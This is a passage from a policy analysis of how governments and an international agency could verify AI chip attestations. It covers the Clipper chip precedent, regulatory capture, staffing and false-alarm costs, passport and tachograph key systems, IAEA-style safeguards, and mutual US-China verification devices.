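| California SB 813 | A designated auditor, if a developer hires one | No | Yes, as part of the auditor's methods |
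| California AB 1405 | A registered auditor | No | Yes, and the auditor must report material gaps |
| White House accord | An outside auditor working with the company | No | Yes, if the company agrees |

### The Clipper chip

The United States once tried to obtain the keys to its citizens' hardware, which none of these laws gives a government. In April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the authorities listen with legal permission. The National Security Agency designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept the details secret.

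Each chip had its own secret key, which the government split into two parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, would hold one part, and a Treasury office would hold the other. Neither agency could decrypt a call alone, but both answered to the same president. Investigators with authority for a wiretap could obtain both parts and combine them.

At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key, along with the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip used the checksum, a short code, to confirm that the block was valid, and did not decrypt the call if the checksum was wrong.

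Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around this and published it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random blocks until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average with the device Blaze tested. The user could then encrypt messages with Skipjack, but the block would contain nothing to help investigators read them. The delay was awkward for a telephone call but less of a problem for stored files or email. The flaw was in the system around Skipjack, and outside experts whom the government had invited to examine the cipher itself had found no weakness in it.

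Civil liberties groups objected that Clipper would let the government access private conversations, and that the public couldn't examine its secret design. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility collected tens of thousands of signatures against the plan. Technology companies expected foreign customers to avoid equipment whose keys US agencies held. Critics also pointed out that criminals could use other encryption, because Clipper was voluntary. Few private customers bought it. In July 1994, Vice-President Al Gore signalled that the administration would consider alternatives for computer networks, and by 1996 the plan had effectively ended.

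The most important difference between Clipper and chip attestation is that anyone who obtained both parts of a Clipper key could decrypt that chip's calls, whereas a regulator can use a GPU's public key to confirm who signed a report but not to read what the GPU is processing. Attestation would also affect far fewer people. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. Developers would also find attestation harder to avoid, because replacing a GPU is much more difficult than downloading another encryption program.

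The comparison with Clipper is closer for the firmware-signing and licence keys, which control what a chip does. Splitting either key between two departments would repeat the mistake made with Clipper. A domestic regulator has little need for these keys, because it can order a company to stop a training run and fine it for refusing. The company can challenge the order in court, ideally before it has to stop the run.

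Blaze's result also supports publishing the design, because an outsider may find a flaw that official reviewers missed, even though modern signatures are far too long to guess the way he guessed checksums.

### Capture and surveillance

A domestic regulator can be too close to the companies it checks, or it can learn too much about them and their customers. The second danger depends heavily on what the reports contain. A firmware version reveals little about a customer, but the future reports that O'Gara and colleagues discuss, on training data and techniques, would reveal more. They warn that governments could use such mechanisms for surveillance and to suppress legitimate activities, and they call for rules on who may see the information and how they may use it. The chips that Ammann and Dalrymple propose would reduce this danger if they proved only what the law requires, such as whether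 a run crossed a threshold.

Regulatory capture seems the more immediate danger while attestations cover only identity and firmware. Regulators already depend on developers' own figures, and under the White House accord the companies will meet to set their own standards. Government secrecy makes capture harder to detect. In a coalition letter of 9 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) objected to a confidential process and urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework for federal reviews of frontier AI systems, which supports his executive order of 2 June.

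| Danger | Safeguard | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Bar staff from negotiating jobs with companies they are checking | They can still hope for a job later |
| Capture | Let employees report misconduct outside their organisation | They may fear for their careers |
| Surveillance | Collect totals, and identify customers only near a threshold | A customer can split its work among several names |
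| Surveillance | Require a court order for any other use of the data | The court may hear only the government's side |

AB 1405 already includes the first two safeguards for private auditors, and a law could extend them to the regulator's staff. Collecting only totals is close to what Egan and Heim propose.

Protecting companies' secrets can also protect a captured regulator. The Illinois Senate's version exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from freedom-of-information requests. Companies have good reasons to want this exemption, but with it a journalist can't find out whether the state ignored a serious finding.

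A regulator could publish some figures without revealing confidential information: how many clusters it checked, how many failed, how many failures it investigated and how long it took. It could also publish how often other agencies asked for the data and how often it agreed. If it reported 40 failed checks and no investigations, legislators could demand an explanation without seeing any company's files.

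## What a public agency needs to run the checks

A government agency needs seven things to check attestations itself, whether for export control or domestic rules. It can build or buy most of them, but several depend on information or code from the chipmaker.

| Component | Purpose | Build, buy or take from the chipmaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Register of chips and owners | Shows which chips should report, and who answers for them | Build, using the chipmaker's serial numbers and public keys |
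| 2. Protected hardware for keys | Guards the agency's own signing keys | Buy |
| 3. Checking service | Checks the reports and signs the results | Build, or adapt the chipmaker's local verifier |
| 4. Landmark servers | Time the chips' replies | Build or rent, but the chipmaker must supply the code that replies |
| 5. Reference values for every firmware release | Show which measurements are good | Take from the chipmaker, and pay a laboratory to examine the firmware |
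| 6. Investigators | Find out why a chip failed | Hire or contract |
| 7. Plan for a stolen key | Keeps the checks running after a theft | Write, but only the chipmaker can replace its own keys |

### Where the difficulty lies

The register is hard to compile. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) warned that US officials had no reliable way of knowing who held AI chips after export. Avellar and Grunewald explain that licence applications and export filings show how many chips a buyer has received over time, not how many are in its data centre today. Most buyers don't have to keep inventory logs, but data centres that BIS has approved in advance under a special programme must keep them, and they report twice a year. BIS could use this arrangement as a model for a wider requirement.

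Keeping a million entries accurate takes more work than storing them. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year, owners would replace about 4,500 of a million chips each year. The agency would have to record each replacement and every resale, including resales in countries that may not cooperate.

To test such a register, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. BIS could lend each owner a replacement in the meantime. An owner who had sold the chips to China would struggle to meet the deadline, though the embassy would need staff who could recognise a relabelled chip.

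The checking service is much easier. A million reports a day is only about 12 a second, which a few ordinary servers could handle. The agency should give each chip its own reporting time, because a million reports arriving together at midnight would overload them.

The landmark servers are also affordable. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The demonstration on H100 chips used Google's cloud servers, so an agency could rent some of its landmarks, though not from a company whose chips it is checking. Avellar and Grunewald would have chipmakers run the landmarks, but at this price an agency can run its own and have evidence that the chipmaker can't alter.

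The agency should put more landmarks near sensitive borders. In the trial described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the location estimate was accurate to about 79 km where landmarks were dense and to 298 km where the nearest usable one was farther away.

The agency needs the chipmaker most for reference values. It could check the chipmaker's list of these values by buying a few chips, installing each firmware release and recording the measurements the chips report. To judge the firmware itself, the laboratory needs the source code and enough time to read it before the release reaches customers.

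The agency's response to a stolen key depends on which key it is. If someone steals the agency's result-signing key, the agency can repeat the checks on its stored reports and sign the results with a new key. If someone steals the chipmaker's root key, the agency can accept only chips that were already in the register. If someone steals the firmware-signing key, the agency can refuse any version it hadn't approved before the theft, but it has to wait for the chipmaker to repair the chips. The agency and the chipmaker should rehearse these responses together at least once a year.

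### A thousand alarms a day

Investigators are likely to be the largest cost. Suppose one million chips report daily and 0.1% fail for innocent reasons, such as a network fault or maintenance. The agency gets 1,000 false alarms a day. If each takes 30 minutes to investigate, that is 500 hours of work a day, or about 67 investigators working 7.5 hours each.

The agency would have to fill these 67 positions every day, including weekends. If each employee works 220 days a year, the agency needs about 110 employees.

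Now suppose smugglers have diverted 100 of the chips and the check flags 90% of them. On the first day, the share of alarms that are real is

90 ÷ (1,000 + 90) ≈ 8%.

After the first day, almost all new alarms are false, because the agency already has files on the 90 chips that keep failing. If smugglers diverted 100 chips gradually over a year, the agency would see 90 real cases among roughly 365,000 false alarms, or about one in 4,000. Few investigators would still be checking carefully by the time they reached a real case.

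Weekly reports would cut the work by a factor of seven, assuming 0.1% of reports still fail. They wouldn't make the alarms more reliable, and a diversion could go unnoticed for up to a week.

Retries help with both problems. At the rate above, breakdowns that require a replacement would cause only about 12 of the 1,000 daily alarms. Most of the others probably have temporary causes, so the service could keep trying a silent chip for a day before it alerts anyone. The table assumes a day of retries clears 90% of the innocent failures and none of the diverted chips.

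| Arrangement | False alarms a day | Investigators on duty | Real alarms in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily reports | 1,000 | 67 | 8% |
| Weekly reports | 143 | 10 | 8% |
| Daily reports with retries | 100 | 7 | 47% |
| Weekly reports with retries | 14 | 1 | 47% |

Daily reports with retries seem the best of these options. The agency would employ about 11 investigators instead of 110 and still learn of a loss within about two days.

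Retries can also help someone cheat. If a diverted chip has a 10% chance of passing each time, independently of earlier attempts, three attempts raise its chance of passing at least once to 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%. The agency should therefore retry chips that don't respond, but investigate at once when a chip sends a bad signature or reports unknown firmware.

Thirty minutes is enough to read the logs and call the owner. For cases this doesn't resolve, Avellar and Grunewald describe video walkthroughs, in which an auditor tells data centre staff where to point the camera and which rack to open. Unpredictable instructions make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video. A physical visit is more reliable, if the inspectors know who they are meeting. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

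Visits would soon become the bottleneck. If 1% of the 100 daily alarms left after retries led to a visit abroad, officers would have to make 365 visits a year, or 3,650 if 10% did.

### What agencies have now

Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget*, that the bureau had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas in the 2026 fiscal year. Each official would have to make about 15 visits on top of their other work if the total were 365, and an unrealistic 146 if it were 3,650.

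Kessler told Congress that enforcement staff already had more cases and leads than they could handle. The enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions, so an alarm desk of 110 people would take up more than a third of those positions. For the 2027 fiscal year, the administration requested $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas for enforcement. It requested $450 million for BIS as a whole, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The BIS request includes 38 engineers for licensing decisions and technical testimony, some of whom might be able to judge firmware.

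Each enforcement agent at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has an average of 26 cases and another 19 leads, according to the agency's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). That load may grow, because the Senate has passed a bill that would reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling and require BIS to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

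BIS would need better systems as well as more people. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) examined checks connected with Russia and Belarus in the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years. Staff chose which shipments to check by searching millions of records by hand and keeping spreadsheets. One employee looked back 12 months, and another looked back up to five years. Officers rated 94 of 676 checks "unverified", meaning they couldn't complete them, for instance because they couldn't find the business.

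The auditors also found that BIS had closed only 7 of the 290 cases it opened in that period, because a case usually takes four to five years. A chip that failed a check today might be nearly obsolete before anyone paid a penalty for moving it. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) reports that a later audit found BIS verifies less than 1% of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong.

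Agencies that specialise in AI have more of the right skills but fewer people. The EU's AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission gave these figures in a parliamentary reply, reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Forkast, a trade publication, gives a later total of roughly 165. Pour Demain, in a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose AI.

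The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, has a budget of about $15 million a year, according to the think tank IFP. IFP puts the full cost of a technical specialist at about $350,000 a year, so the budget would pay for around 43 specialists if CAISI spent it on nothing else. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027, while IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million for the work it already has. FedScoop reports that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to give CAISI $100 million but withdrew it, saying it wasn't yet possible to know what CAISI would need.

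The UK commits much more relative to its size. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of government spending that the UK devotes to its AI Security Institute. But the institute, like CAISI, mainly tests AI models, and someone who can find dangerous behaviour in a chatbot may not be able to find a hidden function in a GPU's firmware. CAISI is at least in the same department as BIS, so it could lend engineers to BIS without a new law.

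A technically competent service for a million chips would not be very expensive. Eleven investigators and ten firmware specialists would cost about $7.4 million a year at IFP's rate. Landmarks would bring the total, excluding laboratory fees, computers and travel, to between $10 million and $20 million, which is at most about 9% of BIS's 2026 budget. The agency may have more trouble finding the firmware specialists than paying them.

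### Passport keys and tachograph keys

Public bodies already run cryptographic key systems of this kind. The best documented is the Public Key Directory (PKD) of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. The chip in an electronic passport holds data signed by the country that issued it. A border officer in another country needs the issuing country's certificates to check the signature, and the directory lets states share these certificates without each pair of countries having to exchange them separately.

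ICAO runs the directory through a contractor, under a board drawn from the participants. The ICAO PKD Board's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 107 participants at the end of 2025. ICAO's master list then held 536 certificates from 95 issuers. ICAO held 24 ceremonies that year to import new keys, 13 of them with a representative present in Montreal. The board reports no unplanned downtime in 2025.

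Each participant pays $18,421.85 for 2026, less than in 2025 because a new contract lowered the operator's fee. ICAO (2026) reports 110 participants for June, so the fees total about $2 million a year.

ICAO acknowledges that not all members make full use of its directory. It urges them to upload all their data and to use the directory at their borders, and the board has paired struggling countries with experienced ones. A chip register would have the same problem if owners joined it but didn't keep their entries current.

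ICAO has also replaced its contractor without losing the service. The German state printer Bundesdruckerei won a public tender in 2015 and handed over to Netrust in 2026, according to Bundesdruckerei's *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026). The change took about a year from contract signing to launch. A group of members supervised the work, and the board's chairperson took part in the acceptance test. ICAO's secretariat then took charge of security management and more of the user support.

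The European Union uses a different model for the keys in digital tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre runs the root authority, ERCA, and a laboratory that tests whether equipment from different makers works together, according to the presentation *Legal status of Digital Tachograph System, European Root Policy, Version 2.1*. *Digital Tachograph System European Root Policy*, by Bishop and Nordvik, sets the rules that national policies must meet. For example, ERCA approved the Dutch policy in *Approval NL Policy digital and smart tachographs* (2025) and said it was ready to serve the organisations working under that policy.

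The tachograph documents are better evidence of how to divide the work than of how reliably the system runs. The most useful difference from AI chips is that a public body controls the tachograph root key. An agency could gain some of that control without changing the chips by signing its own certificate for every public key in its register.

Neither system is a model for investigating failed checks. A border officer can question the traveller at the desk when a passport fails, but an agency may be thousands of kilometres from a GPU that fails its check.

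### Hire, contract out or supervise the vendor

Hiring gives the agency the most control, but it is slow. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the office recruited researchers from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute after its launch in 2024, but the posts of lead scientific adviser and head of the safety unit stayed empty for some time. In the US, the Government Accountability Office found that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had no long-term workforce plan and had last planned its workforce bureau-wide in 2016, so BIS would start without a good estimate of the staff it needs.

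An agency can add inspectors sooner by contracting out. In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposes private auditors that BIS would accredit and oversee. Importers of certain chips would have to hire one, and competition would encourage auditors to find cheaper ways of detecting diversion. To stop importers from favouring lenient auditors, BIS could assign the auditors and collect the fees itself, as with location companies. BIS would still need its own staff to repeat some inspections, and no accreditation system exists yet.

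Letting the vendor run the service under audit is quickest, since NVIDIA's service already works. The risk is that the agency gradually loses the ability to understand what it approves, the same risk aircraft regulators took with Boeing. Auditing the signatures would do little to prevent this. Checking a million signatures takes so little computing that the agency may as well repeat every check itself and save its few experts for firmware changes and for failures that the vendor has explained away.

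A sensible agency would combine the three. It should hire its own staff to judge firmware and to make the decisions that can harm an owner or clear a violator. It can contract out the first call to an owner, routine site visits and landmark hosting. The vendor can supply reference values, help diagnose faults, and run the checking service for the first year or so while the agency builds its own. The agency should set an end date for that arrangement before it begins, because it will have less reason to finish its own service once the vendor's is working well.

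### How to tell that the agency depends on the vendor

The simplest way to test whether the agency can work without the vendor is to disconnect the vendor's service for a week and see what stops. The agency should still be able to check chips with approved firmware, time their replies and investigate any that don't reply. It would have to wait for the vendor's help to check chips with new firmware. If it can't check any chips that week, the vendor is in practice the verifier.

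A less disruptive measure is the share of alarms that staff close based only on the vendor's explanation. Suppose the agency closes 1,000 alarms in a month, and for 700 of them the only evidence on file is a note from NVIDIA attributing the alarm to a known fault. NVIDIA may be right every time, but nobody at the agency would know. Staff should reproduce a random sample of these faults on the agency's own GPUs.

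If NVIDIA releases new firmware without giving the laboratory time to examine it, and the agency approves it because thousands of owners have already installed it, NVIDIA is deciding what passes. The agency can avoid this by agreeing a short grace period in advance and keeping a list, which should get shorter over time, of every version it has approved without examination.

Finally, the agency should ask whether another company could take over from the vendor. It needs its own copies of the register, the chips' signed reports and the dated reference values, in a format another company can read, and a contract that obliges the vendor to help with the handover. ICAO's change of contractor took about a year even though the outgoing contractor cooperated, so a contract that lets the vendor leave on three months' notice gives the agency too little time to replace it.

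## A neutral international agency as verifier

A state that would refuse inspections by BIS or NVIDIA might accept them from an agency it helps to run. No such agency exists for AI chips, but researchers have described what one might do, and two nuclear bodies in Vienna already do similar work. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) monitors for nuclear explosions.

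### What the agency would do

The agency could begin by sending inspectors to data centres to count the chips and install cameras that show whether any leave, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. These inspections could start as soon as states allow them, whereas most of the technical methods the paper reviews need years of research.

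Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the agency a longer list of tasks. It would approve a design for the guarantee processor (the extra chip that would monitor an AI chip), oversee the factories that make it, and keep a register of chips, chipmaking machines, chip factories and data centres. Inspectors would visit a random selection of each.

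A member state might try to corrupt the guarantee processors during production. Aarne and Petrie suggest locking the manufacturing machines so that they make only the approved design unless the agency's representative authorises another. Each processor would go to a randomly chosen laboratory for testing, and each finished device to a randomly chosen customer, so a saboteur couldn't control where a bad batch went. The agency would also examine about one device in 1,000 closely. If an attacker slipped in *n* altered devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 altered devices but under 10% for 100. These inspections would therefore help somewhat against a large secret training run, which needs many altered devices, but hardly at all against the theft of a model, which may need only one.

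Checking what the chips compute is harder. Uranium leaves traces an inspector can pick up on a cloth, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that nothing physical in a data centre distinguishes permitted from prohibited computation. Harack and colleagues propose doing this check in a separate, neutral data centre, which an international institution could run and both sides could inspect. The inspected state's data centre would first send out cryptographic commitments, short codes that commit the state to one account of what its chips did without revealing that account. Later the state would load the full records into the neutral centre. Software approved by both sides would confirm that the records matched the commitments and obeyed the rule, and the centre would then delete the records and release only the result.

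If the software couldn't settle a case, a human assessor could read the records and report only a yes or no. Assessors would remember what they read, so Harack and colleagues suggest barring them from working for any state or leading AI company for several years. They also consider making assessors live in isolation for years, though they think this is unworkable in most cases.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a technical body to coordinate verification, under an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.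 The United States and China would also keep checking each other independently, so neither would have to rely on the technical body alone.

### Operating licences from an international regulator

An agency that held a key for signing chip licences could stop chips as well as check them. Petrie and colleagues explain that only an expiring licence is a reliable off switch, because an owner can block a stop signal before it reaches the chip. They would let the licence require signatures from any one government on a list, a majority of them, or all of them.

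Requiring more signatures makes a licence easier to block, as with any threshold signing. But if one signature is enough, a listed government can license its own forbidden data centre, and under a majority rule, a majority bloc can act against the other governments.

Licences would be particularly useful when chips go missing. If a state reported that a fire had destroyed 5,000 chips, the agency could stop licensing them. Any chips the state had hidden would then stop working, while a state that had told the truth would lose nothing. The agency would still have to convince its members that nobody had secretly issued licences for those chips, which Petrie and colleagues consider harder than proving that a licence was issued.

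A regulator could also put the rules into the chips' firmware. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, all the major states sign each new version, and old versions expire. Extending an old version would take fewer signatures, so that one state couldn't stop every chip by refusing to sign. But a state could then sign a stricter version in public and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Inspectors would have to check the version on each chip, but the state could claim that the chips it didn't present had been lost in transit.

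Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on checking alone would probably be more stable than one the chips enforce. If one state breaks a checking-only agreement, the others can drop their own limits immediately. If the chips enforce the limits, a state that has secretly learned to defeat them would gain a lead while its rivals worked out how to unlock their own chips. This is a good reason to set up an agency without a licence key at first.

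### Seals, cameras and borrowed instruments

IAEA inspectors work in plants that someone else owns, with instruments that the operator also uses. An international agency verifying evidence from AI chips would be in the same position.

The IAEA's simplest tool is a metal seal. An inspector threads a wire through the lid of a container and joins the ends inside a metal cap that has unique marks on its inner surface. The agency records the marks beforehand and checks them when the seal comes back to Vienna. The seal shows if someone has opened the container, but doesn't prevent them from opening it. Electronic seals record each opening, and the agency's cameras digitally sign their images, so an operator who handles the recordings can't alter them without being detected.

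In a large plant, a second set of instruments may be too expensive or get in the way, so the IAEA sometimes shares the operator's. It does so only if it can still reach its own conclusions. It can take the signal from the sensor before it reaches the operator's computer, and seal the cable and cabinet in between. It can also test the instrument with a reference source that the operator hasn't handled, and send samples to its own laboratory. The agency also has specialists try to defeat a device before adopting it.

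Most of these methods have an equivalent for chips. A computing job of known size can serve as the reference source for a GPU's counters. For a separate signal, Baker and colleagues propose network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. Both sides would vet the devices, and some could be added to existing chips. Baker and colleagues warn that analyzing the data still poses unsolved technical problems and would need small computing clusters that both sides trust.

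Seals are less convenient in a data centre than on a container of uranium, because chips break and need replacing. Harack and colleagues note that an inspector might have to be present whenever technicians opened a sealed group of chips. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year, a site with 100,000 chips would need more than one visit a day. The operator could save up repairs for a weekly visit, but would have to run with a few failed chips until then.

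The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on these checks, which it calls safeguards. They cover more than 1,300 facilities and other locations under agreements with about 190 states, an average of around €115,000 per site. At that rate, checking 1,000 data centres would cost €115 million a year, about the price of 4,000 H100s. That estimate is probably too low for large data centres, where equipment changes much faster than in a nuclear plant. The limit of 16 H100s would also bring in many small sites unless states moved their chips into fewer facilities, as Scher and colleagues intend.

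### Who draws the conclusion

IAEA inspectors report to the director general, who reports to a board of 35 member states. The board decides whether a state has broken its obligations. If it finds non-compliance, it informs the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) leaves each member state to judge whether an event was a nuclear test, rather than putting the question to a vote. Its treaty isn't in force, so it can't yet carry out the inspections the treaty allows, but its network of more than 300 stations and laboratories is mostly complete. The stations record vibrations, sounds and radioactive particles, and digitally sign the data before sending it to Vienna. The organisation gives all members a list of the events it has detected, along with the underlying data.

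| | IAEA | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the equipment | The agency, sometimes sharing the operator's | Usually the host state |
| Who sees the data | Mainly the agency's staff | Every member |
| Who judges | A board of member states | Each member for itself |
| Main weakness | Politics can delay or block a finding | Members without experts depend on others' analysis |

If an agency verifying AI chips shared its data with every member state, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) does, no majority could hide evidence from the rest. In August 2019, several Russian monitoring stations stopped sending data to the CTBTO within days of an explosion at a Russian missile test site. Other members could see the gap themselves, although the CTBTO couldn't force Russia to explain it.

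But a seismic station reveals much less about its host than a chip's report might. If every member received the raw reports, each would learn which firmware its rivals ran and perhaps how busy their data centres were. A chip agency could instead give all members the pass or fail results, the number of chips that had not reported and the cryptographic commitments, and keep the rest in the neutral data centre. Members could then judge for themselves what a missing report meant, but would have to trust the shared software's findings about a training run.

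### When a state ends cooperation

In December 2002, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear complex, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the council passed no resolution against the country until July 2006, after North Korea had tested missiles. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that October.

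The inspectors' removal gave other governments almost four years' warning of that test, though they failed to prevent it. A chip agency might give much less warning. With 100,000 GPUs each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a state that expelled the inspectors could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, and 10²⁶ in 29 days.

Iran has shown that a state can also withdraw gradually. From February 2021, it let some IAEA cameras keep running but kept the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. A signature prevents a state from altering a recording, but not from withholding it. A chip agency should therefore have the commitments sent abroad as the chips produce them, even if the full records stay in the country.

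The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iran suspended cooperation by law in early July, and the inspectors left. Some returned in August, and in September the two sides agreed on steps for resuming inspections, but Iran declared that agreement void in November after the board demanded more information. By then inspectors had visited some of the sites that had not been attacked, but not the bombed enrichment plants. The IAEA could no longer verify the location of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade.

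Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attacks. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a state with valuable data centres may fear that an enemy would use a register of their locations to choose targets.

Harack and colleagues suggest discouraging states from leaving the agreement by having each keep some of its chips in a neutral country and lose them if it leaves. Like agency-controlled licences, this gives outsiders power over the state's computing, and the neutral host could seize anything on its territory. Harack and colleagues would spread verification centres over several countries so that no host could extract concessions by threatening to close one.

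### One member's chips

An agency with impartial staff may still get its information from one side. To check NVIDIA's chips, it would need the company's certificates and reference values, and probably some former NVIDIA engineers. If the US government ordered NVIDIA to mislead the agency, the staff could apply the rules fairly and still approve chips that should fail. An agency checking Huawei's chips would depend on China in the same way.

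The IAEA has a milder form of this problem. The United States pays about a quarter of its regular budget, and several members donate equipment and expertise, but the agency can check a country's claims against the physics of radioactive decay, which no member controls. In 1992, its analysis of samples from North Korea contradicted the country's account of how often it had separated plutonium. A chip laboratory has less independent information to check against, because only the manufacturer knows what the chip is supposed to contain.

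The laboratory would still be useful for taking chips apart and comparing them with the manufacturer's design documents, as Petrie and colleagues propose. This could expose a chip that differs from its documents, but not a flaw that appears in both. The agency would also need to read the firmware's source code. Harack and colleagues point out that Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine source code in tightly controlled premises, so there is precedent for asking NVIDIA to do the same.

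Open designs would reduce the agency's dependence further. Aarne and Petrie argue that chip companies rush their products to market and that customers are poorly equipped to judge how secure those products are. They recommend building on open projects such as OpenTitan, a design for a security chip. Publishing a design may not be enough, since experts have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in published encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have experts from rival states justify each design choice to one another. This could produce a trusted guarantee processor, but it would still sit beside an NVIDIA GPU.

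If the rivals couldn't agree on one processor, each bloc could make its own. All data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one would then achieve little unless the blocs colluded. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the security measures might then add 10% to the cost of a chip instead of 5%. However, either bloc could stop the chips by making its processor produce a wrong output.

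Staffing rules can reduce the risk from insiders. Aarne and Petrie propose checking factory staff for links to intelligence agencies and keeping an observer from each major bloc on site. But if the agency barred everyone who had worked for a leading chipmaker, it would have few experts left. Member states can also interfere with staffing. The IAEA lets an inspected state reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced.

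Member states could also co-sign firmware, so that NVIDIA couldn't update governed chips on its own. But a co-signature adds little protection if the signer doesn't understand the code, and a state without its own experts would be approving updates on someone else's advice. A national agency could test its independence by disconnecting the vendor for a week. A neutral agency should be able to keep checking chips that run approved firmware for a year without the vendor, in case the vendor's government orders the vendor to stop helping.

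### Too early for an agency?

Petrie and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult to find or create an institution that every major power would trust to inspect its AI programme and enforce rules. They would rather trust open, tamper-proof hardware that reveals only what an agreement requires. Scher and colleagues want an agreement soon, but concede that the political will for the one they propose doesn't yet exist.

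An agency would also take much longer to set up than NVIDIA took to introduce its tracking requirement, because it would first need an agreement on its powers, then a budget, staff and laboratories. Harack and colleagues say that construction of the neutral data centre could plausibly start at once, but they know of no public solution robust enough to protect it from a determined state.

The risk of leaks is another serious objection. Every member will want its own nationals on the staff, and any of them could pass secrets to a government. Harack and colleagues note that an international institution has to be open enough for its members to trust it but secure enough to handle sensitive work. The agency could keep owners' names and sites in separate records, but an inspector who visits a data centre learns both.

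These arguments are strong against giving an agency licence keys or access to military data centres now, but weaker against starting one with modest tasks. Better hardware wouldn't remove the need for an agency, because Petrie and colleagues themselves expect an international body to register powerful chips and oversee production of the trusted components. The IAEA began work in 1957, 13 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, so it had inspectors and procedures when states needed them. A chip agency could start as a laboratory that tests open designs and tries out seals and sensors at a few civilian data centres whose owners volunteer.

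A neutral agency would be most useful to states that can't check others themselves. Harack and colleagues consider an international institution particularly valuable for complicated arrangements among three or more states, though they take no position on whether AI agreements need one. The United States and China have their own chipmakers and intelligence agencies, and could start checking each other before an international agency was ready.

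## Rival states that check each other

If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, each would want a device in the other's data centres to record what the chips were doing. China would have to be sure that an American device in a Chinese data centre didn't leak secrets, such as a model's weights or the existence of a military project. The United States would have to be sure that the device's reports were true. Arms controllers call the first assurance certification and the second authentication.

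Giving both assurances is hard because either state could alter the device while holding it. American inspectors who bring it from home and install it at once could have hidden a transmitter inside. Letting Chinese technicians keep it for a month first to look for a transmitter would give them a chance to make it under-report. Each state therefore wants to be the last to handle it.

### Building a device that neither side controls

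Nuclear arms controllers have worked on this problem for decades. Their first remedy is to design the device jointly from open plans, so that both sides' engineers know what every part is for. A simple device is best because it has fewer places to hide anything. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built a prototype warhead detector around the 6502, a 1975 processor with a few thousand transistors, compared with 80 billion in an NVIDIA H100. Experts can examine the 6502 under a microscope, and nobody in 1975 had a reason to sabotage it for a future inspection.

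The two states then build many copies, and each picks some at random to take apart in its own laboratory. It can cut these copies open because nobody will ever use them near secret information. The rest go into the data centres. A state that has doctored some copies can't stop the other state from picking them.

Each state also puts its own seal on every remaining copy, so that neither can open a copy without the other finding out. When a copy breaks, its replacement must come from the same sealed stock. Otherwise, the state that supplies it will have handled it last.

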